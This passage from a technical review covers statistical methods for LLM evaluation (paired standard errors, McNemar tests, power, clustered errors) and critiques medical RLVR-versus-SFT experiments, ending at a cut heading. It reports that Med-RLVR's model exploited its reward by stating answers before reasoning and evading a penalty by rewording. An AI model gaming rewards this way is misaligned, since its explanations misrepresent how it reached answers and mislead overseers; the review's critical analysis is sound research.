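| Total | 1,273 | 818 |

If the two models had taken different sets of questions, their variances would simply add up. On MedQA each accuracy has a standard error of 1.40 points, so the gain would have one of √(1.40² + 1.40²) = 1.98. But the models took the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of this effect cancels when one subtracts them. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

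standard error of the gain = √(SE_f² + SE_b² − 2r × SE_f × SE_b)

where SE_f and SE_b are the standard errors of the trained model f and the base model b, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. In the example r is about 0.5 on both tests. The gain then has about the same standard error as a single accuracy, which is 1.4 points on MedQA and 1.75 on MMLU-Pro Health. The 95% intervals are 3.2 to 8.7 points for the MedQA gain and −1.5 to 5.4 for the other.

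The counts in the table lead to the same result. If g is the share of questions that only the trained model gets right and l is the share that only the base model gets right, the gain is g − l and its standard error is √((g + l − (g − l)²)/n).

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the models differ. If training had made no difference overall, each of these would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. On MedQA there are 322 such questions, and they split 199 to 123. The test statistic is

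z = (199 − 123) ÷ √322 = 4.2

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2 times in 100,000, so the p-value is 0.00002. On MMLU-Pro Health the split is 111 to 95, z is 1.1 and the p-value is 0.26. When the models differ on only a few questions, the exact coin-toss probabilities are more accurate than this approximation. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to the exact probabilities when the models differ on fewer than 25 questions. It also computes most of the other intervals and tests in this section from a table of question-level results.

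Another general method is the bootstrap. One draws 1,273 questions at random from the 1,273 in the test, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each question keeps both models' scores, to preserve the pairing. One computes the gain on this new set, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the gains as the confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages, but it is convenient for macro-F1 and other scores with complicated formulas. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals about as unreliable as the simple ones when there were few questions. If a model answers every question correctly, for example, it also has a perfect score in every resample, so the interval for its accuracy has zero width.

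All these methods need the results for each question. When a paper gives only overall accuracies, a reader has to guess the correlation r. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually close to that of one model's accuracy. When the two accuracies are equal, this means assuming r = 0.5. The tests Wang discusses in detail cover programming and mathematics, so the rule is only a starting point for medical questions.

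### The difference in gains

In the example, the model gained 6 points on MedQA and 2 on MMLU-Pro Health. To check whether the 4-point difference, two thirds of the MedQA gain, was specific to MedQA, one needs a confidence interval on that difference.

Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, a short note for medical researchers, give the method. When two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

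√(1.40² + 1.75²) = 2.24 points

The difference in gains is therefore 4 points, with a 95% interval of 4 ± 1.96 × 2.24, or about −0.4 to 8.4. We cannot tell from these data whether the gain shrank or carried over, because the interval contains both 0 points, which would mean that all of it carried over, and 6 points, which would mean that none of it did.

The gain is significant on MedQA (p = 0.00002) and not on MMLU-Pro Health (p = 0.26), but significance on only one test does not show that the gains differ. The p-value for the difference between the gains is 0.07, and part of the contrast in significance arises because MMLU-Pro Health has fewer questions.

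Altman and Bland illustrate the mistake with trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment reduced fractures by 33% in younger women (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22). A direct comparison of the two effects gave p = 0.2, so there was no good evidence that the effect depended on age. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes the same mistake in a well-known experiment, where the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game involving trust (p = 0.04) but not in one involving only risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin acts specifically on trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

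Judging by eye whether two confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference between gains. Suppose two gains are 7 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1.5. Their intervals overlap (4.1 to 9.9 and −0.9 to 4.9), but the difference of 5 points has a standard error of 2.1 and is significant.

The formula requires independent estimates, so the two tests should not share questions. If the OOD test consists of reworded ID questions, the analysis should pair each original question with its reworded version. The difference for each pair is the change in score on the original minus the change on the reworded version, and the standard error is that of these differences across pairs.

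The result also depends on r. If the models' scores correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the interval on the difference in gains would be 0.6 to 7.4, and we would conclude that the gain did shrink. At 0.3, it would be −1.2 to 9.2. The same four published accuracies are compatible with all three intervals, which is a strong reason for researchers to release question-level results.

### How many questions are enough?

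The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. By convention researchers aim for 80%. To achieve that with a 5% significance threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). For a gain of δ, the number of questions needed is

n = 2.8² × v ÷ δ²

where v is the variance of the question-level differences. It is about 0.25 in the example, so detecting a gain of 3 points takes roughly 2,200 questions, more than MedQA has. Miller reaches a lower figure of 969 for a 3-point difference, in an example where each question has a precise score without any random variation in the answers. Even for that case the figure is off. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12, and the answer should be 727.

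A difference between two gains is harder to detect than a single gain because it combines the sampling errors of both. If the true difference in the example is 4 points, the study had only about a 43% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% requires reducing the standard error from 2.24 points to 4 ÷ 2.8 = 1.43. This would take about 2.5 times as many questions in both tests, or roughly 3,100 for MedQA and 2,000 for MMLU-Pro Health. Adding questions only to MedQA would never be enough, because the standard error of the MMLU-Pro Health gain alone is 1.75 points.

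Showing that a gain did carry over is even harder. Researchers would have to decide in advance how much shrinkage they consider negligible, say 2 points, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. In the example, this would take nearly five times as many questions, even if the two observed gains were identical.

### Several answers to each question

Nobody can easily add 1,200 questions to MMLU-Pro Health, but it is cheap to have the models answer each question several times. A reasoning model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If one averages K answers to each question, the variance of an accuracy becomes

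(variance between questions + variance between answers ÷ K) ÷ n

Miller works through a case in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are sampled, because the variation between questions remains.

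Sampling several answers per question can improve the precision of gains more than that of accuracy, since pairing already removes much of the variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that variation between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a difference as variation between answers to the same question. If the ratio were exactly half in the medical example, questions would account for a fifth of the variance and answers for the rest. Four answers per question would then cut the variance to 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.4 of its former value, equivalent to having 2.5 times as many questions. If the difference in gains were still 4 points, its interval would narrow to about 1.2 to 6.8.

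It is uncertain whether medical exams behave like MATH500. On a programming test, Wang found that differences between questions contributed more noise than differences between a model's answers to the same question when the models ran at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random their text is. Researchers can measure both contributions once they have several answers per question.

Evaluators who sample several answers per question should average each question's answers before computing the standard error. Treating four answers to each of 818 questions as 3,272 independent results would make the interval far too narrow. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is not a good substitute for averaging. Miller explains that it changes the behavior under study. Averaging can reduce variation between answers to the same question, but a lower temperature may turn this into variation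 between questions, which averaging cannot reduce. For example, the model may now always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one that it used to get right 40% of the time.

### Questions that share a case

The formulas so far treat every question as independent. Many medical tests contain several questions about the same patient or case report, and a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. Ten such questions therefore provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

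The remedy is to add up the deviations from the average within each group, or cluster, before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

The standard error of a gain is based on each question's change in score rather than its score. When questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Using real results, Miller compared clustered standard errors, which account for this, with naive ones, which treat questions as independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the naive one of 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9. On another reading test with fewer questions per passage, it was 1.1.

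LiveClin, the test built from recent case reports, has about 4.7 questions per case. If scores within a case correlated at 0.3 (an assumed value), the standard error would be about 1.45 times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. Rewordings and translations of the same question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions for its bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow when there were few clusters.

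### What the intervals leave out

Even a correctly computed interval covers only the chance error from sampling questions and answers. Several other sources of error can be as large.

The first is training. Retraining the same base model with another random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the sampled attempts, produces a somewhat different model. The intervals above apply to one trained model, whereas papers usually draw conclusions about a training method. If gains on MedQA varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (again an invented figure), the standard error for the method after one run would be √(1.4² + 1.5²) = 2.05 points instead of 1.4. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one test they differed significantly more often than chance would predict, and on another less often, so one cannot assume that the variation is negligible.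 The best approach is to train several times and compute the difference in gains for each run. The spread between runs does not capture the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run is tested on the same questions and an unrepresentative set would affect them all.

The measured gain also depends on the prompt and the method of extracting answers, as the previous section described, and adding questions does not correct for that. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which one model grades another. Standard errors that ignored the wording of the prompt and the choice of grading model were 53% to 70% too small. The problem worsens as tests get bigger, because adding questions shrinks only the part of the error that researchers compute. The questions in the study were about safety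 and political ideology. Because models graded the answers, the figures are more relevant to HealthBench than to MedQA, where a script can check the chosen letter.

Testing on more benchmarks raises the chance of a false positive. If training has no effect and a paper tests it on eight independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 34%. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, with no corrected value allowed to fall below the one before it. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine models on the full MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs, though each would pass the 5% threshold alone. Chandrahas had no question-level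 results and so could not run a paired test, which might have found some of these gaps significant. A later section covers a comparison of released medical models with their base models that shows how much significance testing can change the conclusions.

Picking the best of several checkpoints by test score has a similar effect, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Researchers should choose the checkpoint using questions that are not in the test set.

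### A guarantee about other questions needs data from them

The largest uncertainty these intervals leave out is the effect of the distribution shift itself. An interval from MMLU-Pro Health applies only to similar questions, not to clinical notes. Likewise, an interval from one hospital's X-rays covers only further patients at that hospital. For a claim about hospitals in general, each hospital is a cluster, and data from a single hospital cannot be used to estimate how much results vary between hospitals.

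One might hope that theory could close the gap by deriving a guarantee from the training data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest for RLVR. They use the PAC-Bayes approach, which relies on the idea that a small change to a model cannot store the answers to many questions. If a change to the weights fits into C bits and the model still does well on m training questions, it must have learned something more general. With probability at least 1 − δ,

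acc_P(f) ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√K) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m)

where K is again the number of answers per question. To make C small, they first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the normal way and then had a second copy imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, which they rounded to five possible values. One of their four training sets was a mix of 438,908 general-knowledge questions that includes MedQA. The change to that model fits into 3,710 bits. Across the four sets, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the accuracy they measured and 9 to 51 points above that of the base model.

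This is an impressive result, but it is a guarantee about P. For a different distribution Q, Zhu and colleagues prove another bound:

acc_Q(f) ≥ accuracy on m′ labelled questions from Q − (1 + 1/√K) × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m′)

The bound is now the model's score on a sample from Q minus a margin for chance, with no term for the training data. With 818 questions, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 5.3 points. The bound also requires that nobody used the sample to choose the model, for example by picking the checkpoint with the best OOD score.

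Some such requirement is unavoidable without assumptions about how P and Q are related. If two hospitals label identical X-rays differently, as in the earlier example of doubtful shadows, a model that gives the first hospital's answer is wrong at the second. Its training data are the same at both hospitals, so no calculation from those data alone can guarantee high accuracy at both. Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees across domains, and in nine of 12 combinations these exceeded the base model's accuracy, but they used labelled questions from the target domain for each one.

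### What to report

A paper that claims a gain does or does not carry over should give:

- the training data for the stage under study, and how each test differs from them
- the number of questions in each test, the number of cases or other clusters, and the number of answers per question
- the accuracy of the base model and the trained model on each test, with Wilson intervals for small tests or scores near 100%
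- the gain on each test, with a paired interval and the number of questions that only one of the models got right
- the difference in gains, with its own interval
- the number of training runs and the gains from each
- the prompts, temperature and answer-extraction method for both models
- all the tests, checkpoints and comparisons that the researchers tried, and any correction for their number
- a file with the score of each model on each question, so that others can recompute the intervals

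## Training experiments on medical text

Researchers can check whether a gain carries over by training a model on one set of medical questions and testing it on another. Most of these experiments compare RLVR with SFT. Ren and colleagues express the common view that reinforcement learning strengthens medical reasoning beyond what imitation alone can achieve. A stronger claim is that gains from RLVR also transfer better to unfamiliar questions. Med-RLVR is the simplest medical test of this claim.

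### Med-RLVR

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with no previous training in following instructions. They made ten passes through MedQA's 10,178 training questions, using the original version with more than four options. The model had to write its reasoning and the letter of its answer in separate marked sections. An attempt earned 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format, even if the letter was right. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

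For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on the same questions, each paired only with its correct answer. This SFT baseline also had ten passes through the data, and they tried three learning rates to make it competitive. They then tested both models on MedQA, which is in-distribution, and on the 818 questions of MMLU-Pro Health, which are out-of-distribution.

The SFT and RLVR models did about equally well on MedQA, but the RLVR model scored about 8 points higher on MMLU-Pro Health. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the SFT model probably relied on shortcuts and spurious correlations, while the reasoning learned through RLVR was more robust. They note that this fits a general claim by Chu and colleagues (2025) that models memorise when trained with SFT and generalise when trained with reinforcement learning.

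They also read the model's output during training and distinguish six stages:

1. The model ignores the required format and gives short, unstructured replies, although it can already reason to some extent.
2. It follows the format but is wordy.
3. Its reasoning becomes more concise.
4. It gives the answer away at the start of the reasoning section, for example by opening with "The correct answer is C", and adds a short explanation.
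5. It reasons step by step before the marked section begins and puts little more than the conclusion inside it.
6. It moves the reasoning back into the section and keeps it short, though some replies still exploit the reward.

The fourth stage makes the conclusion about robust reasoning harder to accept, because an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped the model to find it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to penalise giving the answer early, but the model then revealed it early in other words. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They also found no cases of the model checking its own work, and the reasoning was much shorter than is usual in mathematics. It would help to know the out-of-distribution accuracy at each stage, because the later reasoning could not explain the improvement if most of it came when the model learned the format.

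### Was it the method or the reasoning?

The 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The paper's error bars show one bootstrap standard deviation, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the standard error of a difference on 818 questions is about 1.75 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 11.4 points. This interval doesn't account for differences between training runs, but the baseline is a larger problem.

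The SFT model could only output an answer, because that was all its training examples contained, while the RLVR model wrote out its reasoning first. Either this difference or the difference in training method could have produced the gap. The range of answer letters may also contribute. MedQA's options in this version run to about F, while those of MMLU-Pro run to J. A model trained for ten passes on only the earlier letters may be less likely to choose G, H, I or J. This would be easy to check by splitting the results by the position of the correct answer.

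In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on m23k, a collection of about 23,000 exam questions with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They trained one version on the answers only and the other on R1's reasoning as well, then tested both on 11 sets of questions, most of them from sources outside the training data. These experiments led to their BioMed-R1 models.

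| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy over 11 tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None, direct prompt | 44.4 |
| None, step-by-step prompt | 51.6 |
| SFT on answers only | 47.8 |
| SFT on R1's reasoning and answers | 56.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.3 |
| SFT on R1's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 58.8 |

Adding the reasoning to the SFT examples raised the score by 8.3 points, about as much as the whole advantage in Med-RLVR. The 95% intervals on the two SFT scores extend less than a point either way. A gap the size of Med-RLVR's can therefore arise from changing the SFT examples alone, without reinforcement learning. The models and tests differ from those in Med-RLVR, so this does not prove that the earlier gap had the same cause.

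The table also shows that the measured gain from reinforcement learning depends on the baseline. Reinforcement learning alone scored 6.5 points higher than SFT on answers, but 1.8 points lower than SFT on R1's reasoning, even though it used 7,627 additional questions. SFT on answers scored lower than the untrained model with a step-by-step prompt.

Training on another model's reasoning does not always help, however. Adding GPT-4o's reasoning changed accuracy by +1.2 points for the medical-o1 training collection and −1.2 points for MedReason. Thapa and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning helped more because its chains are much longer. SFT on R1's output also has an advantage unrelated to the algorithm, because R1 is a far stronger model and its output includes medical facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may not know.

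### Where SFT keeps up, and where it does not

Thapa and colleagues' results favour reinforcement learning as a second stage after SFT. They took 7,627 hard questions that seemed to require reasoning. Mixing these into the SFT data, with reasoning by R1, gave 56.8%, while using them for GRPO after SFT on m23k gave 58.8%. GRPO was also ahead with two other sets of 7,627 hard questions, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. The advantage was consistent across the three sets, but the comparison is not perfectly even because the GRPO models had extra training on top of a finished SFT model. They also report that SFT followed by reinforcement learning held up better on out-of-distribution tests, although the effect was weaker when they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

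*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on roughly the same 40,000 medical questions, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The SFT model was trained on written-out reasoning, and the reinforcement learning model was rewarded when a second model judged its answer correct. The paper reports that SFT scored higher across five medical tests, but its figures conflict. In one sentence, both methods average 49.8% and yet SFT leads by 4.6 points, while in the main results SFT scores 52.8%. The comparison is weak evidence for either method because of these conflicts and because SFT made three passes through the data, while reinforcement learning had only 20,000 attempts in all.

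In the same paper, the effect of reinforcement learning after SFT depended on the starting model. With the ordinary Qwen model, it added 9.0 points on MedQA, a source of the training questions, and 9.2 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, which was outside the training data, but only 2.2 on MedXpertQA. The researchers also applied both stages to a Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, mainly on mathematics and code. For this model, reinforcement learning lowered the MedQA score by 3.1 points and caused larger losses outside the training data, of 11.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 15.4 on PubMedQA.

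SFT on reasoning can also improve results on an unfamiliar exam without reinforcement learning. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) uses 34,293 chains of reasoning for MedQA and MedMCQA questions in English, Italian and Spanish. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy on MedExpQA, which supplied no training questions, by an average of 4.8 points. Putting two worked examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it by only 1.8 points. The experiment did not test reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which method transfers better.

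*Med-R³* (2025), in contrast, found that reinforcement learning generalised better even than SFT on reasoning. Its models can look up documents while they work. On the medical questions of MMLU, which were out of distribution, the SFT model trailed two models trained with reinforcement learning by 9% and 10%, a much larger gap than on the in-distribution tests. The paper attributes this to memorised patterns of problem-solving. Reinforcement learning may also be better at teaching models to search for documents, so the result may not apply to models that answer from memory.

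### Better than SFT, or better than no training?

A method can beat SFT out of distribution simply because SFT made the model worse. The natural baseline for Med-RLVR is therefore the model before fine-tuning, prompted to reason. Zhang, Liu and colleagues plot this model's scores with direct and step-by-step prompts, but they report Med-RLVR's 8-point advantage only relative to SFT. Med-U1, a larger experiment, shows why the choice of baseline matters.

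*Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five datasets at once, using GRPO and no SFT. The datasets cover hospital discharge summaries, patient cases, MedXpertQA, medical calculations, and exam questions rewritten to require free-text answers. As in Med-RLVR, the out-of-distribution test was MMLU-Pro Health, and the baseline was SFT on the same training data.

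The paper highlights an advantage of about 19 points over SFT for the larger model in subjects such as college medicine and medical genetics. It gives no confidence intervals or question counts, but readers can work out each subject's count from the percentages.

| Subject | Questions | SFT, 7B (%) | Med-U1, 7B (%) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College medicine | 48 | 41.7 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 3.5 to 42.3 |
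| Medical genetics | 54 | 46.3 | 61.1 | 14.8 | −3.8 to 33.4 |
| Virology | 46 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0 | −20.4 to 20.4 |
| All eight subjects | 818 | 43.8 | 56.5 | 12.7 | 7.9 to 17.5 |

The intervals treat the two models' results as independent. With question-level results, they would probably be about 30% narrower, but the estimates for single subjects would still be very uncertain. The 19-point figure is the average of the first two rows, so the figure for all 818 questions is a better summary. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the subject scores imply an overall advantage of 15 points, but the text reports at most 9. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

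Med-U1's 12.7-point advantage over SFT is substantial, but it may come entirely from harm done by SFT. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro Health, the same as Med-U1, averaged over 32 answers per question. If the two evaluations are comparable, Med-U1's training brought no gain on this test. The SFT model went through the data eight times and the Med-U1 model once, so the SFT model may have overfitted. Prompts and settings differed between the two papers, so the true gain from Med-U1's training could be a few points above or below zero. On medical calculations, which were part of its training, Med-U1's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 57.6%.

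Some of Med-U1's in-distribution gains may also come from learning to give answers in a format the scoring script can read. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 8.2% on MedXpertQA before Med-U1 training, less than the 10% expected from guessing, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 6.1%. The most likely explanation is that the script could not find a valid answer in many replies.

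### AlphaMed's gains on other exams

AlphaMed offers stronger evidence that gains from RLVR can carry over. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct with GRPO alone on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They tested out-of-distribution generalisation on four other benchmarks, including the biomedical part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search.

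| Test | 8B, before and after (%) | Gain | 70B, before and after (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (ID) | 58.7, 76.2 | +17.5 | 78.4, 87.5 | +9.1 |
| MedMCQA (ID) | 56.2, 64.5 | +8.3 | 72.5, 75.1 | +2.6 |
| PubMedQA (OOD) | 75.2, 80.4 | +5.2 | 78.5, 80.9 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical (OOD) | 58.7, 66.7 | +7.9 | 74.5, 79.6 | +5.1 |
| GPQA, biomedical (OOD) | 42.7, 58.4 | +15.7 | 55.7, 77.5 | +21.7 |
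| MedXpertQA (OOD) | 13.0, 22.1 | +9.1 | 21.3, 32.6 | +11.2 |

The smaller model gained an average of 12.9 points in distribution and 9.5 out of distribution, and the larger one gained 5.8 and 10.1. By these figures, most or all of the improvement transferred.

Part of the gain may come from prompting. Liu and colleagues list the untrained Llama models only without a step-by-step prompt, but they list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both with and without one. The prompt alone raised Qwen's GPQA score by 10 points, from 42.6% to 52.6%, so it could also account for much of AlphaMed's gain on GPQA. On MedXpertQA, the prompt raised Qwen's score by only 1 point, so prompting is less likely to explain AlphaMed's 9.1-point gain there. With 2,450 questions, the confidence interval for that gain runs from 7.0 to 11.2 points, even when it ignores that both models answered the same questions. Some MedXpertQA questions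 come from US licensing exams, as MedQA's do, so the distribution shift between the two benchmarks is smaller than their difference in difficulty suggests.

In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,200 questions from a single source, with equal numbers at six levels of difficulty. Gains reached 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA, close to those from the full set of 19,178 questions. It seems unlikely that 1,200 questions contain enough medical knowledge to explain this improvement, so the training probably got the model to use knowledge it already had, for instance by making it work through the options before answering.

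Liu and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often the untrained model got them right in five attempts. After training on 2,400 easy questions, which it had got right at least four times, the model matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, on several tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that high scores on current benchmarks may not reflect genuine reasoning ability. Training only on hard questions gave the best results on MedXpertQA but worse results on other tests.

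AlphaMed does not show that RLVR transfers better than SFT, because Liu and colleagues did not also train the same base model with SFT on the same questions. Their nearest comparison is m1-7B, which was trained with SFT on R1's reasoning. AlphaMed-8B beats it on all six tests, by 0.4 to 5.4 points, but AlphaMed-8B starts from Llama and m1-7B from Qwen, and their training questions differ. According to Thapa and colleagues, some of m1-7B's training questions came from the PubMedQA test set.

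### A smaller transfer in G3PO

In a November 2026 experiment, Pronesti and colleagues report smaller gains and a clearer difference between tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the m23k questions without R1's reasoning or SFT. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on MedQA and 2.9 on MedMCQA, which both supplied exam questions for training. It rose by 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro's health questions and 2.4 on its biology questions.

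The difference in gains between MedQA and MMLU-Pro Health is therefore 3.5 points, or about three quarters of the MedQA gain. Pronesti and colleagues report no interval for this difference. The rule of thumb from the previous section would give an interval of −0.8 to 7.8 points for one answer per question. They averaged 32 answers per question, so the real interval is probably narrower, but it may still include zero.

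Their own method, G3PO, changes how the attempts at a question receive credit. GRPO treats all correct attempts alike. G3PO ranks the attempts, with correct ones always above incorrect ones, and uses a second model's score for the reasoning steps to order the attempts within each group. The advantage then falls in equal steps from +2 for the best attempt to −2 for the worst:

advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 ÷ (number of attempts − 1)

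In the earlier example with two correct attempts out of eight, the correct ones would get advantages of +2 and +1.43. The two best wrong attempts would also get positive advantages, of +0.86 and +0.29, so training would reinforce them. In practice, G3PO did better than GRPO on all four tests. It scored 6.0 points higher than the untrained model on MedQA and 3.4 points higher on MMLU-Pro Health.

Pronesti and colleagues also compare their models with released medical models, but these scores are poor evidence about transfer. They report a MedQA score of 24.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, while Liu and colleagues report 72.6%. In the G3PO evaluation, the same model scores 73.9% on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, which have up to ten options. A model that scores this well should not perform at chance level on four-option questions, so the evaluation probably extracted many of its MedQA answers incorrectly.

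### New calculations and free-text answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the out-of-distribution test was another multiple-choice exam. Wang, Yan and colleagues tested a larger shift in *MEDCALC-R1* (August 2026). They used MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a number such as kidney clearance or a stroke risk score. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 9,765 problems and tested them on 1,048 problems, some of which require types of calculation that do not occur in training.

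The models were trained on step-by-step solutions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The GRPO reward depended on the format, whether the number was within an acceptable range, how close it was to the exact value, and whether the formula passed a check by a larger model. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the whole test rose from 12.5% to 40.7% with SFT alone and to 51.3% with both stages.

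On the unseen types of calculation, SFT alone made the models worse than before training, while SFT combined with reinforcement learning made them better. This result supports the claim about RLVR more directly than Med-RLVR does, because the SFT examples contained reasoning as well as answers.

But the scores on unseen types were very low. The model trained with GRPO got 10.6% (Wilson interval 7.3% to 15.0%), and the published percentages imply that it solved 26 of 246 problems. If these problems are part of the main test, the 3-billion-parameter model solved about 64% of the rest. Wang and colleagues also conclude that GRPO generalises better than PPO, which scored 8.5%, but the difference is only five problems.

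The extra rewards seem to have been essential. Without the formula check and the reward for closeness, accuracy on the whole test was 39.6%, slightly below SFT alone. MedCalc-R1 is therefore stronger evidence for a reward designed around medical formulas than for RLVR in general. On CalcQA, a separate set of 100 medical calculations, the larger model improved from 24 to 27 correct answers and the smaller one from 19 to 24. Both gains could easily be due to chance.

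Pronesti and colleagues gave their models 2,242 medical questions that require a written reply, and Claude Opus 5 graded the replies against lists of criteria. The G3PO model earned 48.1% of the available points and the GRPO model 45.4%, so G3PO kept its advantage over GRPO when the format changed from multiple choice to free text. Without a score for the untrained model, it is unclear whether either kind of training improved the written answers.

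### What this design can establish

The table sets out the main experiments.

| Experiment | Training data | Out-of-distribution test | Shift | Baseline on that test | Intervals given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-RLVR | 10,178 MedQA questions | MMLU-Pro Health | Exam source, number of options | SFT on answers; untrained | One standard deviation |
| Med-U1 | Five datasets with several answer formats | MMLU-Pro Health | Exam source | SFT on the same data | No |
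| AlphaMed | 19,178 MedQA and MedMCQA questions | PubMedQA, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MedXpertQA | Exam source, difficulty, number of options | Untrained; other released models | No |
| BioMed-R1 | m23k and 7,627 hard questions | Most of 11 question sets | Exam source, difficulty | Untrained; SFT with and without reasoning | 95% for prompting and SFT |
| MedCalc-R1 | 9,765 calculation problems | Unseen types of calculation | Task | SFT with reasoning; untrained | No |
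| G3PO | About 23,500 exam questions | MMLU-Pro Health and Biology; free-text questions | Exam source; answer format | Untrained, on MMLU-Pro only; GRPO | No |

In a training experiment, researchers control what changes. If two models share a base, training questions and prompts, and only one has gone through RLVR, any difference between them must come from RLVR or chance. Comparisons of released models can rarely isolate the effect of one change, because developers change many things at once.

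To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, an experiment needs at least four versions of the same model: one with no further training and a good prompt, one with SFT on answers, one with SFT on reasoning, and one with RLVR. A fifth version, with SFT on the model's own correct attempts, would be valuable because it would have the same reasoning format as RLVR and no stronger teacher. Any remaining advantage of RLVR would then have to come from how it learns from the attempts. None of the experiments in the table includes this fifth version.

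The tests would also have to be larger. If the real advantage of reinforcement learning over good SFT is about 2 points, as Thapa and colleagues' results suggest, detecting it with 80% power takes around 4,900 questions answered once each, six times as many as MMLU-Pro Health contains.

Even with better controls, the results might not apply to other starting models, since the two Qwen models in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* had opposite outcomes. The choice of tests would also still be narrow. None of these experiments trains a model only on exam questions and then measures its gain on clinical notes, so they don't show whether a model with a better exam score will do better on a hospital's own records.

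## Training experiments on medical images

Several hospitals have released large collections of chest X-rays labelled with their findings, so researchers can train a model on one hospital's images and test it on another's. They have done this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and have also trained models on one type of scan and tested them on others. The results conflict. In one experiment, SFT improved performance on images from an unfamiliar hospital, but reinforcement learning then removed that improvement. In several others, reinforcement learning transferred much better than SFT.

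### ChexReason

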